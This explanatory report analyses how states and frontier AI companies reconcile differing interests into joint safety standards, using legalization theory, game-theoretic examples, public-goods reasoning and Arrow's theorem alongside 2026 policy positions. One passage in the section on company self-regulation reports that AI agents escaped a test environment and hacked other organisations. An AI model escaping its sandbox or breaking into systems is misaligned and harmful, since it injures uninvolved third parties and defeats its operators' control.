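# How the differing interests of states and companies are combined into joint AI safety standards

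## What a joint AI safety standard is and who must agree to it

A joint AI safety standard is a set of safety requirements that several states, several companies, or both accept for the same AI systems. It might cover how a company tests a model before release, or how quickly it must report an accident to the authorities. A law that one country passes for companies within its borders is also a safety standard, but it becomes joint only when others adopt it as their own.

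Joint AI safety standards are discussed mostly in connection with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These few companies work from a handful of countries, but people use their models almost everywhere, so a government acting alone can address only part of the risk it cares about. According to the Dutch government's copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies signed the same text in November 2026. How much a signature commits a government or company depends on the kind of document and on whose consent the signatory still needs at home.

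### Four kinds of document

In the narrow sense, a standard is a technical document written by a specialist body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi adopt this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, though they note that scholars do not agree on one. Their example of an AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work.

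Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Companies adopt many of them anyway because they benefit from doing so. Railway companies, for example, want the same gauge so that their trains can cross borders. But a safety standard mostly protects people outside the company, and Roberts and Ziosi argue that companies typically need pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for their own reputation, before they adopt one. The 50 experts they interviewed reported low uptake of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. Governments can add pressure by citing a standard in legislation, which in effect makes compliance a legal duty.

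A voluntary pledge is a public promise that carries no legal duty. Six American technology companies made one at the White House in September 2026. The accord is called "morally binding" in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

A code of practice sets out how to meet a duty that a statute already imposes. Signing is optional, but organisations covered by the statute must meet the duty whether or not they sign. More than 180 organisations had signed the European Union's code on transparency for AI-generated content when the underlying rules took effect, as Business Today reported in *EU's AI Act goes live*.

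A treaty is an agreement under international law between states, or between states and bodies such as the EU. The AI example is a framework convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, sponsored by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. It covers more than the safety of frontier models. The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows 21 signatories and a single ratification, by the EU, in May 2026. Signing shows support, while ratifying makes the signatory a full party. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not entered into force by September 2026, as the Hungarian outlet Portfolio explained in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).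 Until it does, signatories must only refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. Although it is a treaty, it currently puts less pressure on conduct than the statute behind the EU code does.

### Precision, obligation and delegation

A document's name is a poor guide to how law-like it is. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes measuring how law-like an international arrangement is by three properties. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties, so that others may judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have authorized someone else to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it, and possibly to make further rules. Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of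 the others.

The definition of obligation is slightly broader here because companies also sign joint standards, and many of those texts are not law. Obligation here means how far a text commits its signatories to act, as "shall" does and "should" does not. Four invented sentences about testing models before release show how the properties can vary independently.

| Invented sentence | Precision | Obligation | Delegation |
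|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should give outside testers 30 days with every new model before its release. | High | Low | Low |
| Developers shall test every new model adequately before its release. | Low | High | Low |
| Developers shall test every new model adequately before its release, and the inspectorate shall decide what is adequate. | Low | High | High |
| Developers shall give the inspectorate 30 days with every new model and shall not release it without written approval. | High | High | High |

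Under the first sentence, anyone can check from the dates whether a company has done what the text describes, but a company that allows its testers ten days has broken no promise. Under the second, a company that tests badly has broken its promise, but nobody can show it, because the company's own reading of "adequately" is as valid as anyone else's. The White House accord contains a commitment similar to the first sentence. According to the statement that Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The date is exact, but "will aim to" commits the company to very little.

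The third sentence is as vague as the second, but the inspectorate's decisions will gradually give "adequate" a meaning. Abbott and colleagues cite American antitrust law, where a broad ban on conspiracies in restraint of trade became usable because courts built up precedents around it. International institutions seldom have courts that strong. Abbott and colleagues observe that, in international settings, the parties a vague rule is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves. Precision therefore matters more between states than within one.

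Treaties bind their parties to different degrees. A treaty may require parties only to "endeavor" to do something, or it may let them out of their obligations. Most arms control agreements, for example, let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Abbott and colleagues sort existing arrangements into the eight combinations of high and low obligation, precision and delegation. They place technical standards with arrangements that are precise but low on obligation and delegation. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was high on obligation but low on the other two. The 1987 Montreal Protocol added precise rules but still delegated little. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that high precision may indicate low delegation. In 1998, for example, the United States pressed for exact definitions of every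 crime that the planned International Criminal Court would try, in order to limit the court's discretion.

A "clear" standard is a precise one. "Binding" is harder to define. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether law-like rules change behaviour. A lawyer may call a duty binding even if nothing happens to those who ignore it. This report uses "binding commitment" more strictly, to mean an obligation whose breach has a consequence, legal or otherwise, large enough to affect conduct. Delegation often helps produce such a consequence, because somebody has to establish that a breach took place, but customers or rival states may also impose one.

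A standard's stringency, meaning how much it demands, is separate from all of this. A treaty could be precise, binding and overseen by a court, yet require almost nothing. A precise rule also doesn't always constrain more than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles an hour less than usual. The vague instruction slows them to 40, while a speed limit of 55 doesn't slow them at all.

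Not everyone wants an arrangement that has all three properties in full, either. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) find that states, firms and activists often choose softer arrangements over harder ones.

### The parties

A treaty needs the agreement of governments, and only they can turn a joint text into domestic law. Companies do not normally join treaties, so each state has to decide how to apply the rules to them. The Council of Europe convention lets states do this in quite different ways. In declarations reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway undertakes to apply the convention's principles to private actors, the EU says it will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

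Frontier developers have the models and most of the knowledge of how the models behave. A legislature can regulate developers against their will, but a pledge needs their signature, and even a compulsory test works better with their engineers' help. Developers are therefore parties to a joint standard in their own right, and their preferences may differ from their home government's and from one another's.

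Standards bodies write the text of a standard but do not train models or pass laws. The main international ones are ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. Their influence lies largely in precision, since they can settle what a phrase like "adequate testing" means in a laboratory. Roberts and Ziosi mention competitors such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, and the AI safety or security institutes that several governments have set up, all of which publish guidance that functions much like a standard. Roberts and Ziosi advise the traditional bodies to keep to well-established problems and leave fast-moving technical specifications to newer partners. Non-technical bodies can also be drafters. The Ditchley Foundation, a British-American conference charity, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers accepted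 in late 2026, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

Every government has domestic groups whose agreement it needs or whose opposition it fears, such as legislators, ministries, industries and voters. They are one reason signing an agreement is easier than ratifying it. As Portfolio notes, ratification can require a vote in parliament, negotiation between ministries and a legal review, and sometimes new domestic rules. Domestic groups can also change what a government wants, so the position of the United States, for example, depends on who prevails there at the time. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had placed requirements on developers. In June 2026 he signed an order that created a voluntary review of frontier models before release, as PPC Land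 reported in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

### Five parties and one number

In an invented example, three states, A, B and C, and two companies, D and E, negotiate how strictly developers must test their models before release. They rate strictness from 0 to 10. A rating of 0 could stand for no testing, 1 for tests that each company designs and reports as it likes, 5 for tests that an outside laboratory repeats on every new model, and 10 for months of examination followed by a regulator's approval.

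Each party has an ideal point, the standard it would choose if it decided alone. The fallback is whatever applies if the five reach no agreement. It may be the status quo or a rule that the law imposes; in the example it is 1.

| Party | Ideal point | Distance from the fallback of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 | 1 |
| Company D | 3 | 2 |
| State B | 4 | 3 |
| Company E | 6 | 5 |
| State C | 8 | 7 |

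One state wants the least testing and another wants the most, with the companies in between, so the conflict is not simply between governments and industry. Every party prefers its own ideal point to the fallback level of 1, which is nearly acceptable to State A but far from acceptable to State C.

Each party judges an outcome only by how close it is to that party's ideal point. State B, whose ideal is 4, likes 3 and 5 equally and prefers either to 6. State C prefers 6 to 4, and 4 to 1.

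This example simplifies heavily. A real government may mind a standard that is too lax much more than one that is too strict by the same amount, and real negotiations cover several subjects at once, which the parties can trade against each other. The example also treats the steps on the scale as equal in size and leaves out everything except stringency, including whether a 6 appears in a loose pledge or an exact statute.

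The five parties must jointly choose either one number that will apply to all of them or the fallback. Any procedure that turns several parties' rankings of the options into a single choice is a form of preference aggregation. One candidate is the median ideal point, the middle one when all five are put in order, which is 4, State B's ideal. Another is the mean, 4.6, which is no party's ideal. The example does not yet include a decision rule, so we can't tell which of these numbers, if either, the parties will agree on. The outcome depends on whether all five must consent or three are enough. This question is also open for real AI institutions. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the questions still to be answered.

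## What states and companies want from a standard, and where they conflict

The five parties in the example have ideal points between 2 and 8, with State A wanting little testing and State C wanting a lot. A party's ideal point depends on what it expects to gain and lose as a standard becomes stricter. States and companies count different gains and losses, which leads to more than one kind of disagreement. Negotiators can settle some disagreements by choosing a text, but others reappear after everyone has signed, and in a few cases no text would be acceptable to all the parties.

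### What moves a state

States that use frontier models but do not build them share the risks but earn little of the revenue, so they have reason to want a strict standard. When Singapore joined an international appeal for control of AI in September 2026, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards require international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

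Dependence on foreign models can also lead a state to prefer a less strict standard. India and many countries in the Global South care mainly about who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). A government with that concern may suspect that others will use a strict standard as a reason to withhold models from it.

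A state's position in the AI race also affects what it wants from a standard. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, as the Russian outlet CNews reported in *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). A leading state that wants to stay ahead will resist anything that slows it down, but may welcome a standard that its own companies already meet and its rivals do not. Strict limits could help a state that is behind by slowing the leader, or hurt it by keeping every state at its current rank. We therefore can't infer much about a state's ideal point from its rank until we know what the draft would restrict.

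Sovereignty is a separate concern about who decides. A state may test its companies' models thoroughly and still refuse to let a foreign body order the tests. Smaller states also worry about depending on technology that others own. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister argued that a country should know where its essential computing power comes from, who controls it and what happens if it loses access. Joint rules may give such countries some say over that technology.

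Governments also want their own industries to do well. *Strategic technology competition revisited* (Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, 2025), a study of Chinese policy on AI standards, reports a belief among Chinese officials that the top firms set standards, the next tier develops technology and the third tier sells products. If other countries adopt a standard that a state's companies helped to write, those companies can export without redesigning their products, while foreign competitors have to adapt theirs.

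### What moves a company

A company's most obvious concern is the burden of compliance, which includes engineers' time, testers' fees and delay. But some standards help companies. In *Crafting an AI Compass*, a study of AI standards around the world, Canayaz and Wang (2024) found that standards for such things as machine-learning methods and data interchange encouraged investment, while frameworks for societal and privacy concerns discouraged it. A safety test that can delay a release is probably more like the second group.

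Liability can lead a company to support or oppose a standard. If a model injures somebody, a developer that followed a respected standard may cite that as evidence of reasonable care. The injured person can also use the standard against a developer that fell short of it. A company that expects to comply anyway therefore has less to fear from a standard than one that doesn't.

Developers also differ in how they release models. Some publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run and alter it, but they cannot then recall the copies. A duty to monitor users or shut a model down may be easy to meet for a company that keeps its weights private and impossible for one that publishes them. Governments also take positions on open release. Zhu and colleagues describe China's support for open-source AI as partly a response to American export controls. A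 company's release policy doesn't fully determine its position, however. Mistral and Hugging Face, both known for openly released models, signed the Paris Call of November 2026, a declaration in which developers promised shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Finally, a company may support a costly standard because it burdens competitors more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a testing regime costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for a newcomer that brings in $100 million. If the newcomer leaves the market, the large developer may earn more than it did without the standard.

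This makes it hard to interpret companies' requests for regulation, several of which came in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-backed standards body in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the industry should slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Chris Lehane, also of OpenAI, asked the US government for formal safety standards and a regulator. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports these positions.

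On the safety reading, the companies are sincere. A developer that fears its own technology may be unable to slow down alone, because a less careful rival would take its customers. That gives it good reason to ask for a rule that covers everybody. Employees of AI laboratories made this argument in a letter that Fortune (2026) covered in July. They wanted a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

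Sceptics think large developers want rules that suit them. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, draws on interviews with more than ten people involved in European AI standards. It concludes that experts from technology companies dominate the private bodies whose AI standards will have legal status in the EU, and that they outnumber independent experts and civil society. This shows that companies have the opportunity to shape the standards in their favour, but it is weaker evidence of what they want.

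A company would ask for universal rules under either reading, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motive. A company reveals more when it accepts a burden before its rivals have to. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access without waiting for competitors, and Altman then promised the same. The details of a proposal also help, because a rule limited to the most dangerous models mostly burdens the largest developers, while a flat licence fee mostly burdens newcomers. We cannot tell which reading fits the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan until its rules are public.

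### Choosing a standard and keeping it

In a distributional conflict, the parties all prefer some joint standard to none but disagree about which one to adopt. Suppose States B and C, whose ideal points are 4 and 8, are considering two drafts, one at 4 and one at 6. Both prefer either draft to the fallback of 1, which results if they insist on different drafts. Each cell of the table shows the two states' gains, with State B's first. A state's gain is how much closer the outcome is to its ideal point than the fallback is.

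| | State C insists on 4 | State C insists on 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **State B insists on 4** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **State B insists on 6** | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Game theorists call this situation the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Each state would rather give way than get nothing, but hopes the other will give way first. But once both apply the draft at 4, State C has no reason to abandon it alone, since its gain would fall from 3 to 0.

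More skilled negotiators would not necessarily do better, because two parties may both be excellent at bargaining and still fail to choose the same one of several outcomes that would suit them both. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding the Cuban Missile Crisis.

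A real dispute over wireless networks had some of these features. In 2003 China planned to require its own security protocol, WAPI, in all wireless devices sold in the country, instead of the one used with Wi-Fi. Both sides could gain from devices that worked everywhere, but each preferred a different design. Zhu and colleagues recount that the plan met a global backlash and nearly led to a dispute at the World Trade Organization. China compromised, and Wi-Fi became the global standard, although WAPI remained mandatory in Chinese government departments and similar institutions.

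The enforcement problem is that each party is tempted to break a standard it wants the others to keep. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this as a race between AI companies for a prize. A company that skips precautions develops its system faster and usually beats a careful rival, but it may cause a disaster and lose the prize.

The table illustrates their model with invented numbers. Suppose Companies D and E agree to take precautions that require only time, and nobody inspects whether they do. Skipping the precautions doubles a company's speed but brings a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The prize is worth 10 per unit of time to a careful winner and 20 to one that skips the precautions, because it finishes in half the time. If both companies are careful, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5. If only one is careful, the other wins the race and has a 40 per cent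 chance of keeping a prize worth 20, so it can expect 8. If neither is careful, each can expect half as much, or 4. The table lists Company D's payoff first.

| | Company E keeps the standard | Company E breaks the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Company D keeps the standard** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **Company D breaks the standard** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Company D and Company E each do better by breaking the standard, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and get 4, though both would have got 5 by keeping it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this problem, known as the prisoner's dilemma, to states that develop AI, and describes it as a basic barrier to cooperation wherever no third party can enforce an agreement. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) finds a similar problem in voluntary ethical principles for AI research, since no individual researcher or company has an incentive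 to follow them.

With these numbers, the dilemma exists only when the risk of disaster is between 50 and 75 per cent. Below 50 per cent, both companies would rather race than be careful together. Above 75 per cent, a company does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful too. Two companies that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether they need a standard. The calculation counts only the companies' own losses. If it also counted harm to the public, caution would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

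The political scientist Arthur Stein separated the two problems in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982). He argued that when states mainly need to settle on the same arrangement, the arrangement largely enforces itself, whereas a prisoner's dilemma requires them to define cheating and watch for it. An inspectorate would help Companies D and E. It would do nothing for States B and C while they are still arguing about 4 and 6. (Companies that meet repeatedly may also keep a standard for fear of losing future cooperation, provided that they can detect a breach.)

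Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), objected that scholars had paid too much attention to cheating. In his cases from international communications, states mostly disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to adopt, and the outcome depended on their relative power. A powerful state could influence who took part, move first, or link the issue to others so that refusing had worse consequences. China tried to use access to its market in a similar way in the WAPI dispute, but its opponents also had leverage.

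In a third situation, one party prefers no standard to either draft. State A's ideal point is 2, so it likes the fallback of 1 better than the drafts at 4 and 6, though it would still accept anything above 1 and below 3. If an election moved its ideal point to 1 or below, it would reject every standard stricter than the fallback, and State C would reject every standard laxer than the fallback. No agreement on this scale would then be possible, even with mediation or inspection. Something outside the scale would have to change, such as State A's view of the risk, the fallback, or what the others offer in return.

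This situation can look like a distributional conflict from outside, because a state that wants no standard and a state that is holding out for a better one both refuse to sign. Observers can tell them apart only when somebody offers better terms.

### How separate efforts add up

Economists treat safety from a global disaster as a public good: nobody can exclude others from it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all their benefits. Each company or state may therefore do too little and rely on the others. Whether one party's refusal matters depends on how their separate efforts combine.

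The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), compared public goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts with those that depend on only the smallest effort or only the largest. Suppose five developers make safety efforts of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

| What determines joint safety | Joint safety at first | If the least careful developer adds 1 | If the most careful developer adds 1 |
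|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best single effort | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The total benefit of published safety research is roughly the sum of each developer's contribution, because each useful result adds something. Developers are strongly tempted to rely on one another's research, since a developer that does less saves everything it would have spent on the extra work but loses only its own share of the benefit. An agreement among only some of the developers still helps.

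Protection against theft is closer to a weakest-link problem. Criminals who want a model that could help them design a pathogen need to steal only one, and they will probably choose the developer with the worst security. If one developer puts in 8 units of effort and another puts in 2, the first gains nothing from its last six. But if every developer thinks joint safety is worth the effort of matching the others, none is tempted to cheat, because falling behind would lower its own safety too. Developers then need assurance that everyone will keep up, which a joint standard can provide. If one developer is content with 2, however, an agreement without it achieves nothing, so the others may have to pay for its improvement.

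A method for reliably controlling powerful models could be an example of best single effort. Only one laboratory would need to discover it, because others could then copy it. If one developer already supplies 8, a standard that brought the others up to 6 would add nothing. The parties might still argue over who pays for the research, but they have much less reason to negotiate a common minimum.

Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for parties with enough resources and interest to supply a public good whatever others do. A great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own purposes and protect other countries in the process. They add that separate decisions by several such powers could intensify the race between them.

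Frontier AI safety probably has elements of all three, and people who emphasise different elements will disagree about the value of a joint standard. Those who expect safety to come from the leading laboratory's discoveries will see little need for a global agreement, while those who worry about the least careful developer will want every developer covered.

### The positions taken in 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also said UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and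 bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The Call is not binding, and Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the leaders left the thresholds for later negotiation.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees. If frontier safety is a weakest-link problem, the absence of the United States and China is a serious gap, since they lead the field.

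An absence can have many causes, however, and France's in September was evidently not a rejection of joint standards. Seven weeks later France hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call. Stanciuc counted six state signatories the day after, five of which had also joined the September Call, while the Dutch government's copy lists nine. In the text that the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories name the September Call among the efforts they are building on. The American Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

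Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the American government's position at the UN Security Council on 23 September, rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme of control". He said the United States was already keeping frontier AI safe, and that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He said each country should legislate for its own people (Anews, *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026).

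The United States still seems open to some testing. The voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models, but the same order rejected mandatory licensing, as the GCSP piece notes. The United States therefore objects to binding rules and to delegating authority at least as much as to strict requirements. A state with those objections could still choose to adopt a standard set elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force's rules against money laundering, which many states that aren't full members follow because they consider it in their interest.

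China took the opposite position on institutions. At the same meeting, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global system of governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency measures (CNews). He accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*) and said each state has the right to choose its own AI technologies (the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *Китай призова за развитие на изкуствения интелект в полза на човечеството*). On 24 November he told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology and warned against "erecting technological barriers" (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

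In speeches, Fu asks for both common rules and access to technology, but says little about how strict the rules should be. China could want a strict standard, or a mild one negotiated in a forum where many developing countries have a voice. Its absence from the September Call is consistent with either.

The rivalry between the two countries is a prisoner's dilemma, as many writers describe it, only if both governments would rather restrain themselves together than race. If Kratsios's statement reflects what his government believes, the United States does not want joint restraint through a global institution, so no agreement between the two countries is possible on that proposal.

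The United States and China may still agree on something narrower. The GCSP piece identifies four dangers that worry governments across political systems: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. In May the US Treasury secretary said the two governments would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. On 20 September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns, according to The Jakarta Post. Shared fears make it more likely that both governments prefer some rule to none, although they could disagree about which rule.

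Companies also disagree with each other. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's summary, he argued that no public or private body should govern AI safety and that each company should take responsibility for its own products. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, similarly called safety an engineering problem for companies to solve and warned that regulation could slow innovation.

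There is a case for letting developers set their own safety standards, because they know their systems best and a mistake in a common standard would affect every company that followed it. Customers harmed by an unsafe product can also leave or sue. But the case is much weaker when the victims have no dealings with the developer. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times. Those organisations had not chosen the products that harmed them, so competition for customers could not have protected them.

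### Technical and ethical standards

Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, found that experts from rival countries such as the United States and China readily collaborated on technical AI standards, which they write in transnational standards organisations. She found that governments were much less willing to work together on ethical standards, which they discuss in international organisations.

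She explains the contrast by who belongs to the organisation, what issue it deals with, and what "game" its members play. Engineers who want their products to work together may be in something like a battle of the sexes game, where any common answer is better than none. Governments discussing ethics may have no common answer that they all prefer to the present situation.

She calls her empirical support preliminary. Technical issues usually go to experts in specialist bodies and ethical issues to diplomats, so it is hard to tell which of the three variables matters most. Company interests are another possible explanation. If Canayaz and Wang are right that technical standards encourage investment and societal ones discourage it, companies have good reason to send engineers to meetings on technical standards and lobbyists to meetings on societal ones.

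The finding about governments has held up fairly well. States have since agreed on one treaty with ethical content, the Council of Europe convention, but have been slow to ratify it. At the Security Council meeting, the United States and China disagreed as much as ever about global institutions.

The finding about experts looks less secure. The WAPI dispute had already shown that governments will fight over a technical standard when security and exports are at stake. Zhu and colleagues report that Chinese proposals now meet more scepticism in international standards organisations, and that China increasingly focuses its efforts on countries in the Global South. In May 2023 the United States published its first national standards strategy for critical technologies, which treated standards as a security matter. The strategy still supported leadership by experts, so cooperation in the technical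 bodies may continue even though they have become more political.

Frontier safety standards involve both largely technical questions, such as how to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and political ones, such as how much risk a developer may take before releasing the model. Governments have come closest to agreeing on technical yardsticks. According to the GCSP piece, South Korean rules, a Chinese framework and a draft American bill all use a similar amount of computing power, roughly 10²⁶ operations in training, to help identify the most advanced models. Governments still differ on what the developers of those models must do. The EU imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models, while the American framework for testing before release is voluntary.

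## Whether differing preferences can be combined into one coherent choice

Even if every state and company knows exactly what it wants and says so honestly, the group they form may have no consistent preference.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose States A, B and C have the money and staff to introduce only one joint requirement this year, and must choose among third-party testing (T), incident reporting (R) and licensing (L). State A dislikes heavy regulation, so it ranks licensing last. State B has no testing laboratories, so it ranks testing last. State C wants to stop dangerous models before release, and it ranks reporting last because reports arrive after something has gone wrong.

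| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Testing | Reporting | Licensing |
| State B | Reporting | Licensing | Testing |
| State C | Licensing | Testing | Reporting |

The states vote on two requirements at a time. Testing beats reporting, because States A and C prefer it. Reporting beats licensing, because States A and B prefer it. But licensing beats testing, because States B and C prefer it. So whichever requirement the states adopt, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

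The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox of voting in 1785. Because of it, the order of the votes decides the result. If the chair puts testing against reporting first, testing wins and then loses to licensing. If reporting meets licensing first, reporting wins and then loses to testing. If licensing meets testing first, licensing wins and then loses to reporting. The requirement that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can choose the outcome.

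### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every procedure that avoids this problem with majority voting gives up something else that looks reasonable. His theorem covers any rule that turns the parties' rankings of a fixed list of options into a joint ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the modern form, which has five conditions.

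| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure gives a result for every possible combination of the parties' rankings, including rankings with ties. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking of all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If every party strictly prefers one option to another, so does the joint ranking. |
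| Non-dictatorship | There is no party whose strict preferences the joint ranking always follows, whatever the others want. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The joint ranking of any two options depends only on how each party ranks those two against each other. |

The theorem is that no procedure meets all five conditions when two or more parties face more than two options. Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering, which it fails in cases like the one above.

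The same cycle is the core of a proof. A group of parties is decisive if the joint ranking follows its members whenever they all agree. By weak Pareto, all the parties together are decisive. Suppose a decisive group of two or more is split in half, with one half ranking the options T-R-L, the other half R-L-T, and everyone outside the group L-T-R. Both halves prefer R to L, so the joint ranking must put R above L. If it also puts T above L, the T-R-L half has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers L to T. If it doesn't, L is at least level with T, so R is above T, which only the R-L-T half wants. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else on one pair of options. By independence, it prevails whenever the parties' views on that pair are the same, and a further step extends this to every other pair, so the smaller group is decisive too. Repeating the split eventually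 leaves one decisive party, a dictator.

Hardly any negotiator would drop weak Pareto, since that could mean adopting one draft when everybody prefers another. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that weak Pareto and an unrestricted domain together conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which only that person's preference counts. States that claim sole authority over their own companies want a similar sphere.

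The parties could drop the non-dictatorship condition and let the most powerful state decide. Krasner's cases from international communications suggest that the most powerful state sometimes comes close to deciding alone, but weaker states would have little reason to regard the result as a joint choice.

Negotiators need only one text, not a ranking of every possible text, but without a consistent ranking their choice can depend on the order in which the chair calls the votes. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had expected groups to have a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later answered that a consistent ranking makes the choice independent of how the group reaches it.

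A milder step is to require consistency only of strict joint preferences, not of ties. Testing could then tie with reporting, and reporting with licensing, while testing ranks above licensing. Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, this permits only what he called "liberum veto oligarchies", in which the joint ranking follows a group's members when they all agree and never reverses any one member's preference. A negotiation that needs everybody's consent is an oligarchy that includes every party. It avoids a cycle over testing, reporting and licensing, but it can't choose among them because some party objects to every change.

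Independence is probably the condition that negotiators give up most often. Arrow left the strength of preferences out of his framework because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. But negotiators routinely take strength into account. For example, a state that cares a great deal about licensing and little about reporting will concede on reporting to get what it wants on licensing.

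Points systems violate independence too. Suppose each state gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. Testing, reporting and licensing then tie on three points each. If State B starts to prefer licensing to reporting, licensing rises to four points and overtakes testing, even though no state has changed how it ranks licensing against testing.

### One dimension and the party in the middle

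The remaining option is to give up unrestricted domain. A procedure doesn't have to handle every possible combination of rankings if the parties' actual rankings follow a pattern. The best-known pattern, which Duncan Black identified in 1948, is single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each party's preference declines in either direction from its ideal point. In that case, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) summarise Black's result, the median voter's favourite beats any alternative in a majority vote.

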